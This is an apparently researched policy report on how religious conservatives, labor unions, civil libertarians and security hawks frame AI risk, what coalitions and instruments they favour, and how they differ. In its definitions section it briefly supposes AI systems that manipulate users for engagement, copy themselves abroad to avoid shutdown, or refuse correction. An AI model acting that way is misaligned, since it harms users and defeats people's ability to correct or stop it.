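# How religious conservatives, labor, civil libertarians and national-security hawks describe AI risk, and whether they can agree on safety policy

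## The four groups, and how a description of risk becomes a policy demand

In March 2026 Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, once Barack Obama's national security adviser, both endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a set of principles for artificial intelligence (AI). The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American labor unions, also endorsed it, as did evangelical leaders including the president of the National Association of Evangelicals. These signers disagree about most of American politics and, less visibly, about what is wrong with AI.

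Warnings about AI in the United States come in large part from four groups and the organisations that speak for them. Religious conservatives see AI as a rival to the human person, above all in family life and spiritual care. Labor unions and their allies see it as a way for employers to replace workers and control those who remain. Civil libertarians, who defend privacy, free speech and due process, expect governments and companies to use it for surveillance and coercion. National-security hawks see it as a source of military power that China might master first.

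The four groups overlap. A nurse can belong to a union and to an evangelical church, and a retired officer can distrust both Beijing and the local police. Organisations also cooperate across the groups. The Center for Democracy & Technology, which works on digital rights, and the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility both signed the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), a letter led by labor groups. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from advanced technology, added its name later.

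Each group is also divided internally. National security, for example, has been the basis both for restricting AI development and for speeding up AI adoption. Rice endorsed a proposal to prohibit the development of superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability across most intellectual work) until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Three months later, the White House ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, according to Mintz's *AI* (2026), a law firm's report on Washington.

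### Alignment, oversight and loss of control

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Suppose a company wants a chatbot to help lonely people but trains it to maximise the minutes they spend talking to it. The chatbot may then discourage them from seeing friends, which would be a failure of alignment because it increases talking time without helping them as the company intended.

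Oversight is the ability of people or institutions outside an AI system to inspect, correct, restrict or stop it. A state inspector who can read a chatbot's test results and order the company to withdraw it has oversight, whether or not the chatbot is well aligned.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or shut down a powerful AI system. For example, a program that manages a company's servers might copy itself to machines abroad before its operators can switch off the original.

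An AI system can do what its operator wants without anyone else overseeing it, and much of the politics depends on this distinction between alignment and oversight. A system that tracks protesters exactly as a police chief wishes is aligned with the chief, and scheduling software that fills every minute of a warehouse shift is aligned with the employer. When people object to the intentions of those who build or buy the system, better alignment can make matters worse, and only oversight by somebody else will help.

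### From diagnosis to remedy

Research on framing helps trace an argument from fear to policy. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines the practice as selecting parts of a situation and making them more salient in a text, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience, in order to promote a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. In Entman's example, American reporters during the Cold War picked out a foreign civil war as a problem, named communist rebels as its source, condemned them as atheistic aggressors and endorsed American support for the other side. A reader who had accepted the first three steps was already close to accepting the fourth.

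Selection alone can change which option most people choose. Entman cites an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One response would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Seventy-two percent chose the certain option. When the researchers described the same options by deaths instead of lives saved (400 people die for certain, or a one-third chance that nobody dies), only 22 percent chose it.

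Omission may matter more than wording. Entman observes that before the 1991 Gulf War, American elites debated whether to go to war soon or try sanctions first, with war likely later. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was outside this frame, so it got little publicity and put no pressure on officials. A debate over how to win an AI race with China similarly leaves out other questions, such as whether a school should buy a chatbot at all. But Entman does not think audiences are helpless. Someone with firm civil-libertarian convictions might reject mandatory AIDS testing even if a pollster mentions only public health. The core members of a constituency have similarly firm convictions, and the same message will not move them all.

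Sociologists have studied how campaigners use framing to recruit. In *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, Benford and Snow (2000) describe three framing tasks, which they had named in 1988. Diagnostic framing identifies a problem and whom to blame for it, prognostic framing proposes a remedy, and motivational framing gives people a reason to act. Benford and Snow report some evidence that the diagnosis tends to narrow the range of remedies that look reasonable.

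People can agree that a danger exists and still disagree about its cause. Benford found that peace groups in the nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s quarrelled bitterly over whether to blame moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, an outdated international order, or one or both of the superpowers. Nearly the same list could apply to AI. Two supporters of the March declaration already differ in its announcement, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person", while Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute warns of lost jobs and of power in the hands of a few billionaires.

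The more disarmament activists stressed the severity and urgency of the nuclear threat, the less they believed they could do anything about it. They overcame this by appealing to duty. Anyone who campaigns on the possible loss of control over AI faces the same problem of motivation.

Because AI is new, it leaves more room for these contests than an older subject would. In an unsettled field, people borrow what sociologists call master frames, broad ideas such as justice or fairness that they already use elsewhere. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on 57 interviews with AI professionals and an analysis of large collections of newspaper articles and social media posts. The interviewees used frames to manage four difficulties, including deciding who is responsible for AI's effects on society. If the professionals have not settled that question, it is not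 surprising that religious conservatives and labor answer it differently.

Suppose a school district dismisses its counsellor and gives pupils a chatbot to confide in. A religious conservative who objects will probably begin by saying that a child in distress needs another person, someone who can care about her and answer for what happens to her, and that the district has replaced that person with an imitation. The objector blames the company for designing software to win a child's attachment, and officials for treating counselling as a service that anything could deliver. The remedy is to keep chatbots out of the counsellor's role. Better engineering would not meet the objection, because a chatbot that was better at consoling children would be a stronger rival to their parents and pastor.

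The counsellors' union objects that the district is dismissing a counsellor to save a salary, and that those who stay may have to check transcripts at a pace set by software. It asks for bargaining before the district buys the chatbot, a minimum number of human staff, and the power for a licensed counsellor to overrule the chatbot. The union could accept a chatbot that helps counsellors who keep their jobs, but the religious conservative might still refuse it.

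A civil libertarian worries about the transcripts. What a pupil told the counsellor was confidential, with some legal exceptions, but what she types is stored on a server, where the company can mine it and the police can ask for it. The remedies are short retention, real consent and a warrant requirement. These begin to conflict with the religious conservative's remedies, because a ban on counselling chatbots for minors requires companies to check ages, which can mean collecting more personal data. The March declaration contains a similar tension. One of its principles would stop companies from exploiting data about users' mental states, while another would hold AI in therapy to the duties of the profession, including mandated reporting, the legal duty to tell the authorities about suspected abuse.

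National-security hawks care a great deal about who built the model. If a Chinese company built it, a foreign government might obtain what the children of soldiers and diplomats tell the chatbot in confidence, or influence what it tells them. Hawks therefore want to bar government bodies from buying such models and to test other models for hidden behaviour. Most of their objection disappears if the model is American, but the other three groups' objections do not change.

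Actual organisations mix these diagnoses. All four groups could support a rule that the company must test the chatbot before any pupil uses it, though none would think the rule enough. Religious conservatives could support it to protect the child, labor to slow the hasty replacement of workers, civil libertarians to check for leaks of private data, and national-security hawks to look for foreign tampering.

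### The instruments

The four groups' demands on government mostly concern eight policy instruments. The 2026 examples below are from Mintz unless another source is cited.

- Pre-release testing: evaluation of a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its developer makes it available. Executive Order 14409 created a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days with certain frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.
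- Off switches: guaranteed means for people to shut an AI system down.
- Audits: inspections of a developer's safety practices by independent outsiders, which Illinois legislators voted to require every year of the largest developers.
- Incident reports: prompt notice to the authorities of serious safety failures, within 72 hours under the Illinois bill.
- Liability: legal responsibility for harm, which *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* would place on both the developers and the deployers of AI.
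- Export controls: legal limits on selling advanced chips, chip-making tools or AI models abroad.
- Limits on state use: rules on what police, intelligence agencies and armed forces may do with AI, such as the bar on unlawful surveillance in NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June.
- Preemption: a federal rule that bars or overrides state laws on the same subject. A draft bill in the House would do this for three years to state laws on the development of AI models.

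A union, a church or a civil-liberties group can ask for an off switch without saying who should control it, and groups that agree on the switch may disagree about that. The declaration requires human operators to be able to shut powerful systems down promptly. NSPM-11 bars companies from being able to disable, without the government's prior approval, a system that soldiers depend on.

### How unlike groups ally

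Groups that disagree about what the problem is can still support the same policy. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. People agree on a particular outcome, and on a modest reason for it, without resolving their fundamental disagreements. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) gives the example of a law protecting endangered species, which people may support out of a duty to nature, for the sake of ecological stability, or because an obscure species may yield a medicine. Sunstein also describes the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members could not agree whether to base punishment on what offenders deserve or on what deters crime. They gave up on theory and based their guidelines mainly on average past sentences.

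Sunstein expects agreements of this kind to be stable, because the losers "lose a decision, but not the world" and may win another time. He also expects them to stay open to new facts. Such an alliance can therefore last as long as its goal stays narrow, but its members may not agree on the next question. The idea is harder to apply to campaigns than to courts, because judges have to decide the case in front of them together, whereas a union or a church can walk away. Sunstein also grants that nobody in democratic politics has to keep large theories out of the argument.

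Sunstein distinguishes this from agreement on a broad principle among people who differ over cases, as when legislators require regulation to be "feasible" and leave others to work out what that means. "Humans must remain in control of AI" is such a principle. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) recommends Sunstein's approach to scholars of AI policy split between present harms and long-term dangers, but warns that agreeing on vague principles would discourage open argument and still produce no policy. Even an agreement on a concrete policy may be fragile and temporary, it adds, because nobody has identified the point at which it will break down. It advises tying the agreement to something definite, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

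The political scientist Paul Sabatier put more weight on belief. In his advocacy coalition framework, organisations and officials work together because they share core convictions about a field of policy, such as how serious a problem is and how far government should go. The choice of policy instrument is secondary. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) advise researchers using the framework to follow a policy for ten years or more. By this account, a union and a church that agree only on pre-release testing have a weak alliance, and each should drift back towards older allies once other questions come up. But Ingold, Wiget and colleagues point out in *New issues on the agenda* that the framework focuses on mature fields of policy, and they ask whether the same ranking of beliefs holds for newer issues such as hydraulic fracturing. Their doubt also applies to AI policy, which is new enough that some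 core beliefs may still be forming.

The economist Bruce Yandle, then at the Federal Trade Commission, argued in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that groups can support the same rule without sharing beliefs. Baptists supported limits on alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers profited from the same limits because they sold alcohol illegally. The Baptists supplied a respectable argument, and the two groups never had to meet. Rules with both kinds of support tend to "emerge and endure", according to the summary in Ballotpedia's *Bootleggers and Baptists*.

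If the state bans counselling chatbots in the school district example, churches will have supplied the moral case and licensed counsellors will have lost a competitor. Their union would then be in the bootlegger's position, however sincere its concern for the pupils. A large AI developer could take the same position by supporting a testing rule that its smaller rivals cannot afford to meet. Such an alliance can outlast one built on goodwill because it needs only a rule that remains profitable for the commercial partner. It ends when that partner finds that it would earn more without the rule, whatever the moral partner believes.

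## Religious conservatives: AI as a rival to the human person

Religious conservatives base their case against some uses of AI on the first chapter of Genesis, where God makes human beings in his own image and gives them dominion over the other creatures. Evangelicals and conservative Catholics disagree about much of theology, but they share this premise, and most of what they want from AI policy follows from it.

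The premise is first a claim that people have worth because of what God made them, so a newborn child or a patient with dementia bears God's image as fully as a physicist does. Delegates of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, applied this to AI in June 2023. They resolved that society wrongly bases its idea of humanity on capabilities, when people have a "divinely granted ontological status" (Baptist Standard, *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies*), meaning a standing that comes from what they are. On this view, a machine could outdo people at every task without becoming their equal. In *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, Walter Kim, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, observes that the image of God served to legitimise the power of kings in the ancient Near East, and that Genesis extended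 the honour to everyone, including slaves.

Dominion also brings responsibility. In April 2019 the Southern Baptists' public-policy arm, the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission, published an Evangelical Statement of Principles on AI with about 65 initial endorsers. They denied that any technology should "usurp or subvert the dominion and stewardship" that God entrusted to humanity alone, Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019) reported. They wrote that AI may inform and aid moral reasoning, but people cannot hand their accountability over to it, because God will judge only people, for what they and their tools do. On this account, a judge who imposes a sentence because a program recommended it is still responsible for that sentence.

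Religious conservatives extend the same reasoning from judgment to work, intimacy and worship, though on different grounds. They see work as part of stewardship and as support for households. They hold that intimacy belongs to persons, who can make promises to each other and raise children together, and that worship belongs to God. A machine may help with some of this. In the statement *A Future for the Family*, the conservative scholars Toscano, Morell and colleagues (2025) see danger where a technology stops supplementing human goods and threatens to replace them.

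The 2019 signers wrote that nothing people create can "supplant humanity as His image-bearers", and so they did not fear the future. Six years later, Toscano and colleagues warned that new technology threatens to "supplant the human person and make the family functionally and biologically unnecessary". The two positions are compatible if people can keep their standing while losing the activities that go with it. For example, a mother whose son takes his troubles to a chatbot is still his mother, though she does less of what mothers do. But the case for regulation then rests on the claim that machines take such activities away from families, which evidence can support or contradict.

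The 2019 statement offered little guidance on policy. Its endorsers condemned manipulative data collection and the use of AI for sexual pleasure, but they wrote mostly about concepts. David Brenner of the group AI and Faith told *Christianity Today* that the statement was strong in theology and weaker on the practical problems of new technology. WashU's *Evangelicals take on artificial intelligence* (2019) excerpts an opinion piece in which an evangelical AI scientist pointed out that real AI was mindless and nothing like the android in *Star Trek*, and called the statement disappointing.

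### Idols, companions and parents

Religious critics accuse AI of usurpation most literally when they write about worship. Vatican officials wrote in January 2025 that substituting a human artefact for God is idolatry, and that AI may prove more seductive than older idols, which had mouths but could not speak. Billy Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* quotes the passage. Blaze Media, a conservative outlet, describes a "spiritual theater" of the conflict over AI, in which the first question is whether people are creating a god in the form of superintelligence. Other faith leaders were less stark, writing "We do not fear AI, but neither do we worship it" in a letter to Congress about state laws, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025).

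Transhumanism aims to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body, including ageing and death. Toscano and colleagues want medicine to heal chronic disease but oppose "radical life extension". They also want to support women in bearing children and object to technology that would bypass the female body. Someone who regards the body as God's work will be reluctant to see mortality or pregnancy as a flaw to be fixed. AI is relevant because it speeds up the research. The Institute for Family Studies' *5 Pro-Family Proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025) lists new techniques for gene editing and embryo selection as challenges to the family, alongside addictive algorithms and commercial sexual companions.

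Companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or a lover, are a more immediate worry for religious conservatives. Toscano and colleagues group AI sexual companions with pornography and prostitution, as ways of turning sexuality into a commodity. Toscano also objects to non-sexual companions, and on a Future of Life Institute podcast he discussed why a chatbot's "infinite patience" can harm a child's growth. Presumably a child learns little about living with other people from a chatbot that never gets tired or offended.

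Parents also stand to lose authority. A commentator in The Washington Stand, the Family Research Council's news site, asks whether "the parent or the algorithm" is raising American children. The commentator cites a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 teenagers, 64 percent of whom use chatbots, and a companion survey in which 30 percent of parents did not know whether their teenager did. But only 12 percent of the teenagers had sought emotional support from a chatbot, while more than half regularly used one for schoolwork, which suggests that chatbots so far compete more with tutors than with parents.

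The most detailed demands come from the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank where Toscano directs work on technology. In March 2025 its staff asked the White House to set up a President's Council on Technology and the Family, require assessments of how AI affects families, put a family-focused strategy and staff into AI research and development, balance automation with investment in job recovery and skills, and protect minors from harm. The demand about automation has an economic basis as well as a religious one, because the institute's researchers link men's access to good jobs to their chances of marrying.

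Protecting minors has since attracted the most money. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Pro-family coalition launches to shield children from AI dangers* (2026), nine groups, including the Heritage Foundation, formed the Alliance for a Better Future in March 2026. They planned to spend at least $10 million that year on national and state laws against explicit material, chatbots that groom children and algorithms that coach them in suicide. The institute also supports the GUARD Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. According to the institute's *The Emerging AI Policy Consensus*, the bill would impose age limits on AI companions that simulate human relationships.

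The demand that the law never treat an AI system as a person follows more directly from Genesis. The 2019 signers had already denied that technology should receive human identity or moral agency. The Institute for Family Studies' *New report warns about impact of treating AI as legal person* (2026) gives a practical reason, which is that legal personhood could shield bots from accountability.

### Superintelligence and the letter to the president

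In Genesis, God gives people dominion over the other creatures. A superintelligence that nobody could control would reverse that order, because something people made would have dominion over them. This objection applies even if the machine is not cruel and never causes a catastrophe.

Two evangelical allies of Donald Trump addressed an open letter about AI to him on 21 May 2025. The Reverend Johnnie Moore served on Trump's evangelical board during his first presidential campaign, and the Reverend Samuel Rodriguez, who leads the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, spoke at Trump's first inauguration. Their letter, which the Future of Life Institute hosts under the title *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), favours powerful tools that cure diseases "but not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". Fox News counted 18 signers a week later.

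Moore and Rodriguez asked for much less than that sentence might suggest. They wanted Trump to convene an advisory council, or give the task to an existing body, so that people without commercial motives could consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. They did not ask for legislation or model testing. They also insisted that America had to win the AI race, and said they wanted the AI revolution to accelerate "responsibly". Perrigo explains that the president saw this as a race to be first to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task better than a human expert. The signers therefore wanted their country to be first to build a technology that, by their own account, nobody yet knew how to handle.

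The letter contains little theology for a document by pastors. It cites Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman on the dangers, and says only that intelligence beyond human capabilities raises "profound theological and ethical questions". Representatives of the Future of Life Institute gave it to journalists, and Perrigo reads it as a sign of growing ties between religious and AI safety groups. The doctrine of dominion gives the pastors their own reason to refuse machines beyond human control, and evangelicals had published that reason six years earlier, so the letter's lack of theology doesn't show that they merely lent their names to somebody else's worry. Moore's Congress of Christian Leaders later signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, as Space War reported.

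The Southern Baptists have been more cautious about telling the government what to do. Their 2023 resolution asked that human dignity be central to any regulation of AI, but its most specific request was that users employ these tools in "honest, transparent, and Christlike ways" and never deceive others for unjust gain. None of the eleven texts in the Southern Baptist Convention's *Proposed Resolutions* (2026) is about AI. The closest is about the physical gathering of the church. It states that digital tools "cannot replace the personal ministry of pastors and members" and asks churches to use technology as an aid and to keep baptism and the Lord's Supper out of virtual settings. Delegates adopted a resolution on gathered worship that June, according to Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts set of hot-button resolutions, elects officers* (2026).

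Such resolutions are not binding, but a former head of the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission, writing in The Christian Post's *So. Baptist Convention makes official statement on dangers of AI* (2023), considers them a serious indicator of where Southern Baptists agree at a given time. By that measure, Southern Baptists agreed about church services in 2026, but AI policy was not among the eleven subjects their resolutions covered.

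### Weapons, and the pope

The clearest demand for a law came in April 2026 from twenty leaders of several faiths, by no means all of them conservative. In a letter to the heads of the House and Senate Armed Services committees, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they said the decision to take a life "must never be delegated to a machine". They asked Congress to set legal limits on when and how the Pentagon may deploy autonomous weapons, so that members of the armed forces always make the final decision to kill.

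The Pentagon already had a policy requiring weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", but Axios quotes the signers' complaint that the phrase is ill-defined and that the secretary of defense can change the policy at any time without asking Congress. They wrote after a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to go beyond certain limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In 2025 their theological premise had produced only an advisory council, but this time they used it to support a statute. The premise is perhaps easiest to defend in the case of killing, because hardly anyone doubts that the decision to take a life is a moral one.

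A month later Pope Leo XIV made the same point with more authority in his first encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching, which he signed on 15 May 2026 and released ten days later. Its subject is "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence", according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Signing it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on workers in the industrial age, placed AI in a Catholic tradition critical of unrestrained markets.

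The pope set three conditions for the use of AI in war, according to a summary by the USCCB, the conference of American bishops. A human being must always be accountable, through a clear chain of responsibility. People must keep control of lethal force. Nations must build a shared framework that curbs the arms race and protects civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes the standard for the second condition, "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". The word "self-aware" makes this standard demanding, because an officer who approves a list of targets faster than she can read it has formal control but could hardly claim to have exercised it consciously.

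Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, stood beside the pope at the encyclical's presentation. Wagman (2026) reports that Olah admitted AI companies work under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. In Wagman's summary, the pope called for AI to be "disarmed and regulated".

For American religious conservatives, however, Leo is an imperfect spokesman. PRRI's *Competing Visions of America at 250*, a survey of more than 5,000 adults published in June 2026, found that 41 percent of white evangelical Protestants viewed him favourably, compared with 75 percent of white Catholics. White evangelicals were also the only religious group that liked Trump better than the pope. Catholic Republicans rated Trump higher too, by 76 percent to 67. Hispanic Protestants, the group Rodriguez speaks for, liked Leo least, at 35 percent, although the letter Rodriguez signed in 2025 had cited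 Leo with approval.

PRRI asked about Leo himself rather than his encyclical, so these figures do not show that evangelicals reject its argument. Kim praised the encyclical as an example of moral participation, and had signed an interfaith statement in Rome the previous October. Evangelical leaders can adopt Leo's reasoning without accepting his authority. Their congregations may be harder to persuade when the pope and the president disagree, particularly about weapons, since 59 percent of white evangelicals approved of Trump's handling of the war in Iran.

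### What churchgoers worry about

Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,200 Americans who attended a Protestant church at least once a month, conducted on 2–7 September 2025. Sixty-one percent agreed with the sentence "I am concerned about AI's influence on Christianity", 30 percent of them strongly. Agreement was 67 percent among those with evangelical beliefs and 55 percent among the rest. Lifeway classified respondents as having evangelical beliefs if they strongly agreed with four statements of doctrine. The margin of error was 3.2 points for the full sample and larger for these subgroups.

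The 61 percent figure does not measure support for regulating AI, because Lifeway asked nothing about government. A churchgoer who dreads computer-written sermons can ask her elders to forbid them and still oppose any law on the subject. Baptists in particular have long opposed government interference in preaching. The survey question also did not establish what kind of influence people had in mind.

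Lifeway asked churchgoers about a particular use of AI. Forty-four percent saw nothing wrong with a pastor using it to prepare a sermon, and 43 percent disagreed. Lifeway also telephoned 1,003 Protestant pastors that September. According to Christianity Daily, 10 percent used AI regularly and another 32 percent were experimenting with it, while 38 percent avoided or ignored it. Their most common concern was practical, with 84 percent mentioning that AI makes mistakes. A smaller share, 55 percent, gave the theological reason that God has always communicated through human beings and that AI is not one.

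The polling firm Barna found people who fear AI and rely on it anyway. Christianity Daily's *Half of Practicing Christians Trust AI for Spiritual Growth* reports that 72 percent of practising Christians worry that AI will replace clergy, and 73 percent worry that relying on it could lead people to lose their faith. Christian Daily's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God* reports that about 60 percent of church leaders use AI for personal purposes at least a few times a month. Barna's vice president of research called the results "genuinely confounding". They are easier to explain if people see AI as a tool when they use it themselves and worry about it replacing others.

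### Religious conservatives who want AI sooner

Some believers see spreading the gospel as reason enough to welcome the technology. Moore, Rodriguez and their fellow signers called themselves pro-science and boasted of using the latest technology to reach "countless millions" online. The Southern Baptists also approved of digital platforms as aids to ministry in their 2026 text. If a translation system can carry a sermon into a language no missionary speaks, the duty to evangelise is a reason to use it.

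Others expect large material benefits. Heritage Foundation's *Technology and the Human Person* describes coming "miracles" as well as unprecedented ethical dilemmas, although Heritage's president, Kevin Roberts, signed *A Future for the Family*. *The right's looming war over AI*, a column in the evangelical magazine *World*, describes a 2025 conservative panel at which Tim Estes called on conservatives to defend the human person against the AI companies' business model. Estes runs an AI company himself, and he evidently wants a better AI business rather than no AI.

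Loyalty to the president also weakens the demand for rules. More than 60 of Trump's allies urged him in May 2026 to have the most powerful models tested before release, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found that the opposite view prevailed in the White House, where officials expected light regulation to win the race with China. PRRI reports that 68 percent of white evangelicals regard Trump as a strong leader who should have the power he needs. A pastor who campaigns for binding rules may have to oppose a president most of his congregation trusts. This might explain why the 2025 signers, before suggesting an advisory council, told Trump that Divine Providence had placed him to guide AI.

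### Would a well-aligned machine be acceptable?

Moore and Rodriguez's wording leaves room for alignment research. They oppose machines that "nobody knows how to control", an objection that would no longer apply if somebody learned to control them. The call for a ban on superintelligence that Susan Rice endorsed is also conditional. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists the pope's AI adviser, Paolo Benanti, among the call's signers.

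There is also a religious reason to do alignment research. If God judges people for what their tools do, engineers who release a system they do not understand must answer for the consequences. Joel Thayer's *Human Flourishing in the Age of AI* (2026), written for a think tank close to the president, similarly treats moral discernment as a duty builders owe to users. But alignment research is not among the requests in the 2025 letter or the Institute for Family Studies' five proposals. The institute's request for family-focused staff in research and development comes closest, though it mainly concerns which goals engineers should pursue.

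Better alignment does not help in matters of worship and intimacy, just as it did not help with the school district's chatbot. A program that performed a baptism without error would still be a digital substitute of the kind that the Southern Baptists rule out. In such cases, religious conservatives demand that nobody build the system for that role, or at least that no church or parent accept it.

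The letter on autonomous weapons makes both kinds of argument. Its signers say that "Today's AI is not ready" to make life-or-death decisions, which is an engineering judgement, and also that a machine must never make them. If a future weapon distinguished soldiers from civilians more reliably than any soldier could, the first argument would be a reason to use it, but the second would still rule it out. The encyclical's objection to "opaque or automated processes" also contains both kinds of argument, because researchers might make a weapon's reasoning transparent while leaving it just as automated.

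The hardest case is a superintelligence that governs well, pursues what people would want on reflection, and accepts no correction because it no longer seems to need any. Some engineers would count this as a success for alignment. Under the 2019 statement it would be a failure, however good the results, because people would have ceded responsibilities that God assigned to them. The dignity argument therefore requires oversight more than alignment, with people keeping the power to correct a capable machine and continuing to make the decisions themselves. It also implies that developers should not build a system that nobody could oversee.

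Some Catholics are organising against ordinary chatbots. The Catholic group New Polity planned a conference in Steubenville, Ohio, for October 2026, with support from the Future of Life Institute. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Anti-Chatbot Alliance* (2026) presents the conference as part of a growing alliance against chatbots. The Future of Life Institute campaigns above all against AI that escapes human control, whereas someone who opposes chatbots as such would object even to one under perfect control.

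## Labor unions: AI as a means for employers to replace and control workers

American unions usually object to the terms on which an employer introduces a machine rather than to the machine itself. A program that drafts patients' notes could give nurses more time at the bedside, or it could let a hospital run the same ward with fewer nurses, and the hospital's managers decide which. Unions therefore seek bargaining power and enforceable rules, and they say less about how engineers should build the software.

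The AFL-CIO, which then represented 63 unions and nearly 15 million workers, turned this argument into a set of principles called Workers First on 15 October 2025. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the AFL-CIO compares the arrival of AI with the North American Free Trade Agreement, which in its view brought companies short-term gains and hurt working families. The comparison fits the argument because the damage from trade came from terms that governments and companies chose.

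### Job loss, management by software and professional judgment

Unions talk most about job loss. Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, told the National Press Club in April 2026 that a bank expected AI to displace 7 percent of American workers over the next few years. She rounded this up to 12 million people, according to People's World's *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI*. But Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* pointed out that when the AFL-CIO launched its principles, researchers at the Yale Budget Lab had found no clear disruption of the labor market in the nearly three years since ChatGPT's release. Their finding covered the whole economy, so there could still have been losses in a single trade such as voice acting.

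Delegates of AFSCME, the largest union of state and local government workers, complained in *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026) that officials short of money use the availability of AI as an excuse to reduce services and eliminate jobs. If they are right, officials can cut jobs even when the software cannot do the work, so testing what it can do would not protect these workers.

The second complaint is about algorithmic management, software that hires, monitors, schedules, disciplines or fires workers. *SB 947* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes tools that rank workers, predict what they will do or tell them what to do next. WorkTime ranks office staff by how productive or distracted they seem at their computers. Amadeus HoTSOS sends hotel housekeepers their next task and reorders the list as guests check in.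 Perceptryx offers employers a "Union Vulnerability Index" that flags groups of workers who might organise. In testimony to a House committee, Steffens described an Amazon system that combined data on unionisation efforts at Whole Foods with data on the presence of local union chapters.

Some of these tools make mistakes. One company's AI cameras in delivery vans penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, and the drivers lost bonuses as a result. Better engineering would fix those errors, but it would not help a warehouse worker who skips bathroom breaks to meet a quota.

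The third complaint, loss of professional judgment, comes mostly from nurses, teachers and other licensed workers. The president of National Nurses United told the AFL-CIO's convention in June 2026 that billionaires have "every interest in de-skilling and replacing us", according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*. De-skilling means reorganising a job so that it requires less training and usually pays less. It also weakens oversight, because a nurse who no longer practises a skill will find it hard to notice the software's mistakes.

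### The Workers First principles

The federation lists eight priorities, with collective bargaining first. It wants labor and management to negotiate over new technology before it arrives, and if jobs are cut, it wants workers to get advance notice, income support and retraining. Other priorities would extend union influence to areas where it has been weak, by giving unions a part in publicly funded AI research and in government agencies' decisions to buy AI, and by giving union training centers a central role in retraining. Performers and writers want a rule against training AI on their work without explicit consent and payment.

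The federation's remaining demands apply to the systems themselves. It wants a human to review automated decisions, and workers to be able to appeal those on scheduling, pay, discipline, hiring and firing. Employers would have to explain these decisions in plain terms. Workers could override an AI system on professional grounds without retaliation, especially where lives are at stake. The federation also wants tests "before and during use", protection for whistleblowers, a ban on discriminatory systems, and penalties large enough to change what AI companies and employers do.

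This list partly overlaps with the demands of people who worry about frontier models. Perhaps the most useful overlap is the proposed protection for whistleblowers, which would cover an engineer at an AI company as well as a warehouse worker. But the AFL-CIO does not say who should run the tests, or what result would keep a system off the market. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads California's union federation, said at the launch that unregulated AI poses "an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity", according to the AFL-CIO. However, none of the eight priorities deals with a system that has escaped human control.

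### Human-decision rules in the states

The AFL-CIO set up a task force on state laws in the summer of 2025, after the Senate dropped a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. In 2026 Shuler went to Sacramento with union leaders from California, Iowa, Nevada, Georgia and North Carolina to demand state rules, as the federation announced in *Labor Leaders Call on State Governments to Protect Workers from AI*. California went furthest, on its second attempt. Minnesota's legislature adjourned in May without protecting workers from AI, although nearly 2,000 health-care workers there had already won a joint committee with management on its effects, according to the St. Paul Union Advocate's *Poll shows workers trust unions to deliver AI guardrails* (2026).

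The first attempt was SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have stopped businesses from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire people. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025, two days before the AFL-CIO published its principles, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). Newsom said he shared the concern of the bill's author, but objected that it would have required notices from businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". He also objected that it would have stopped employers from using customer ratings as the main input to a system, a practice that could reward good workers.

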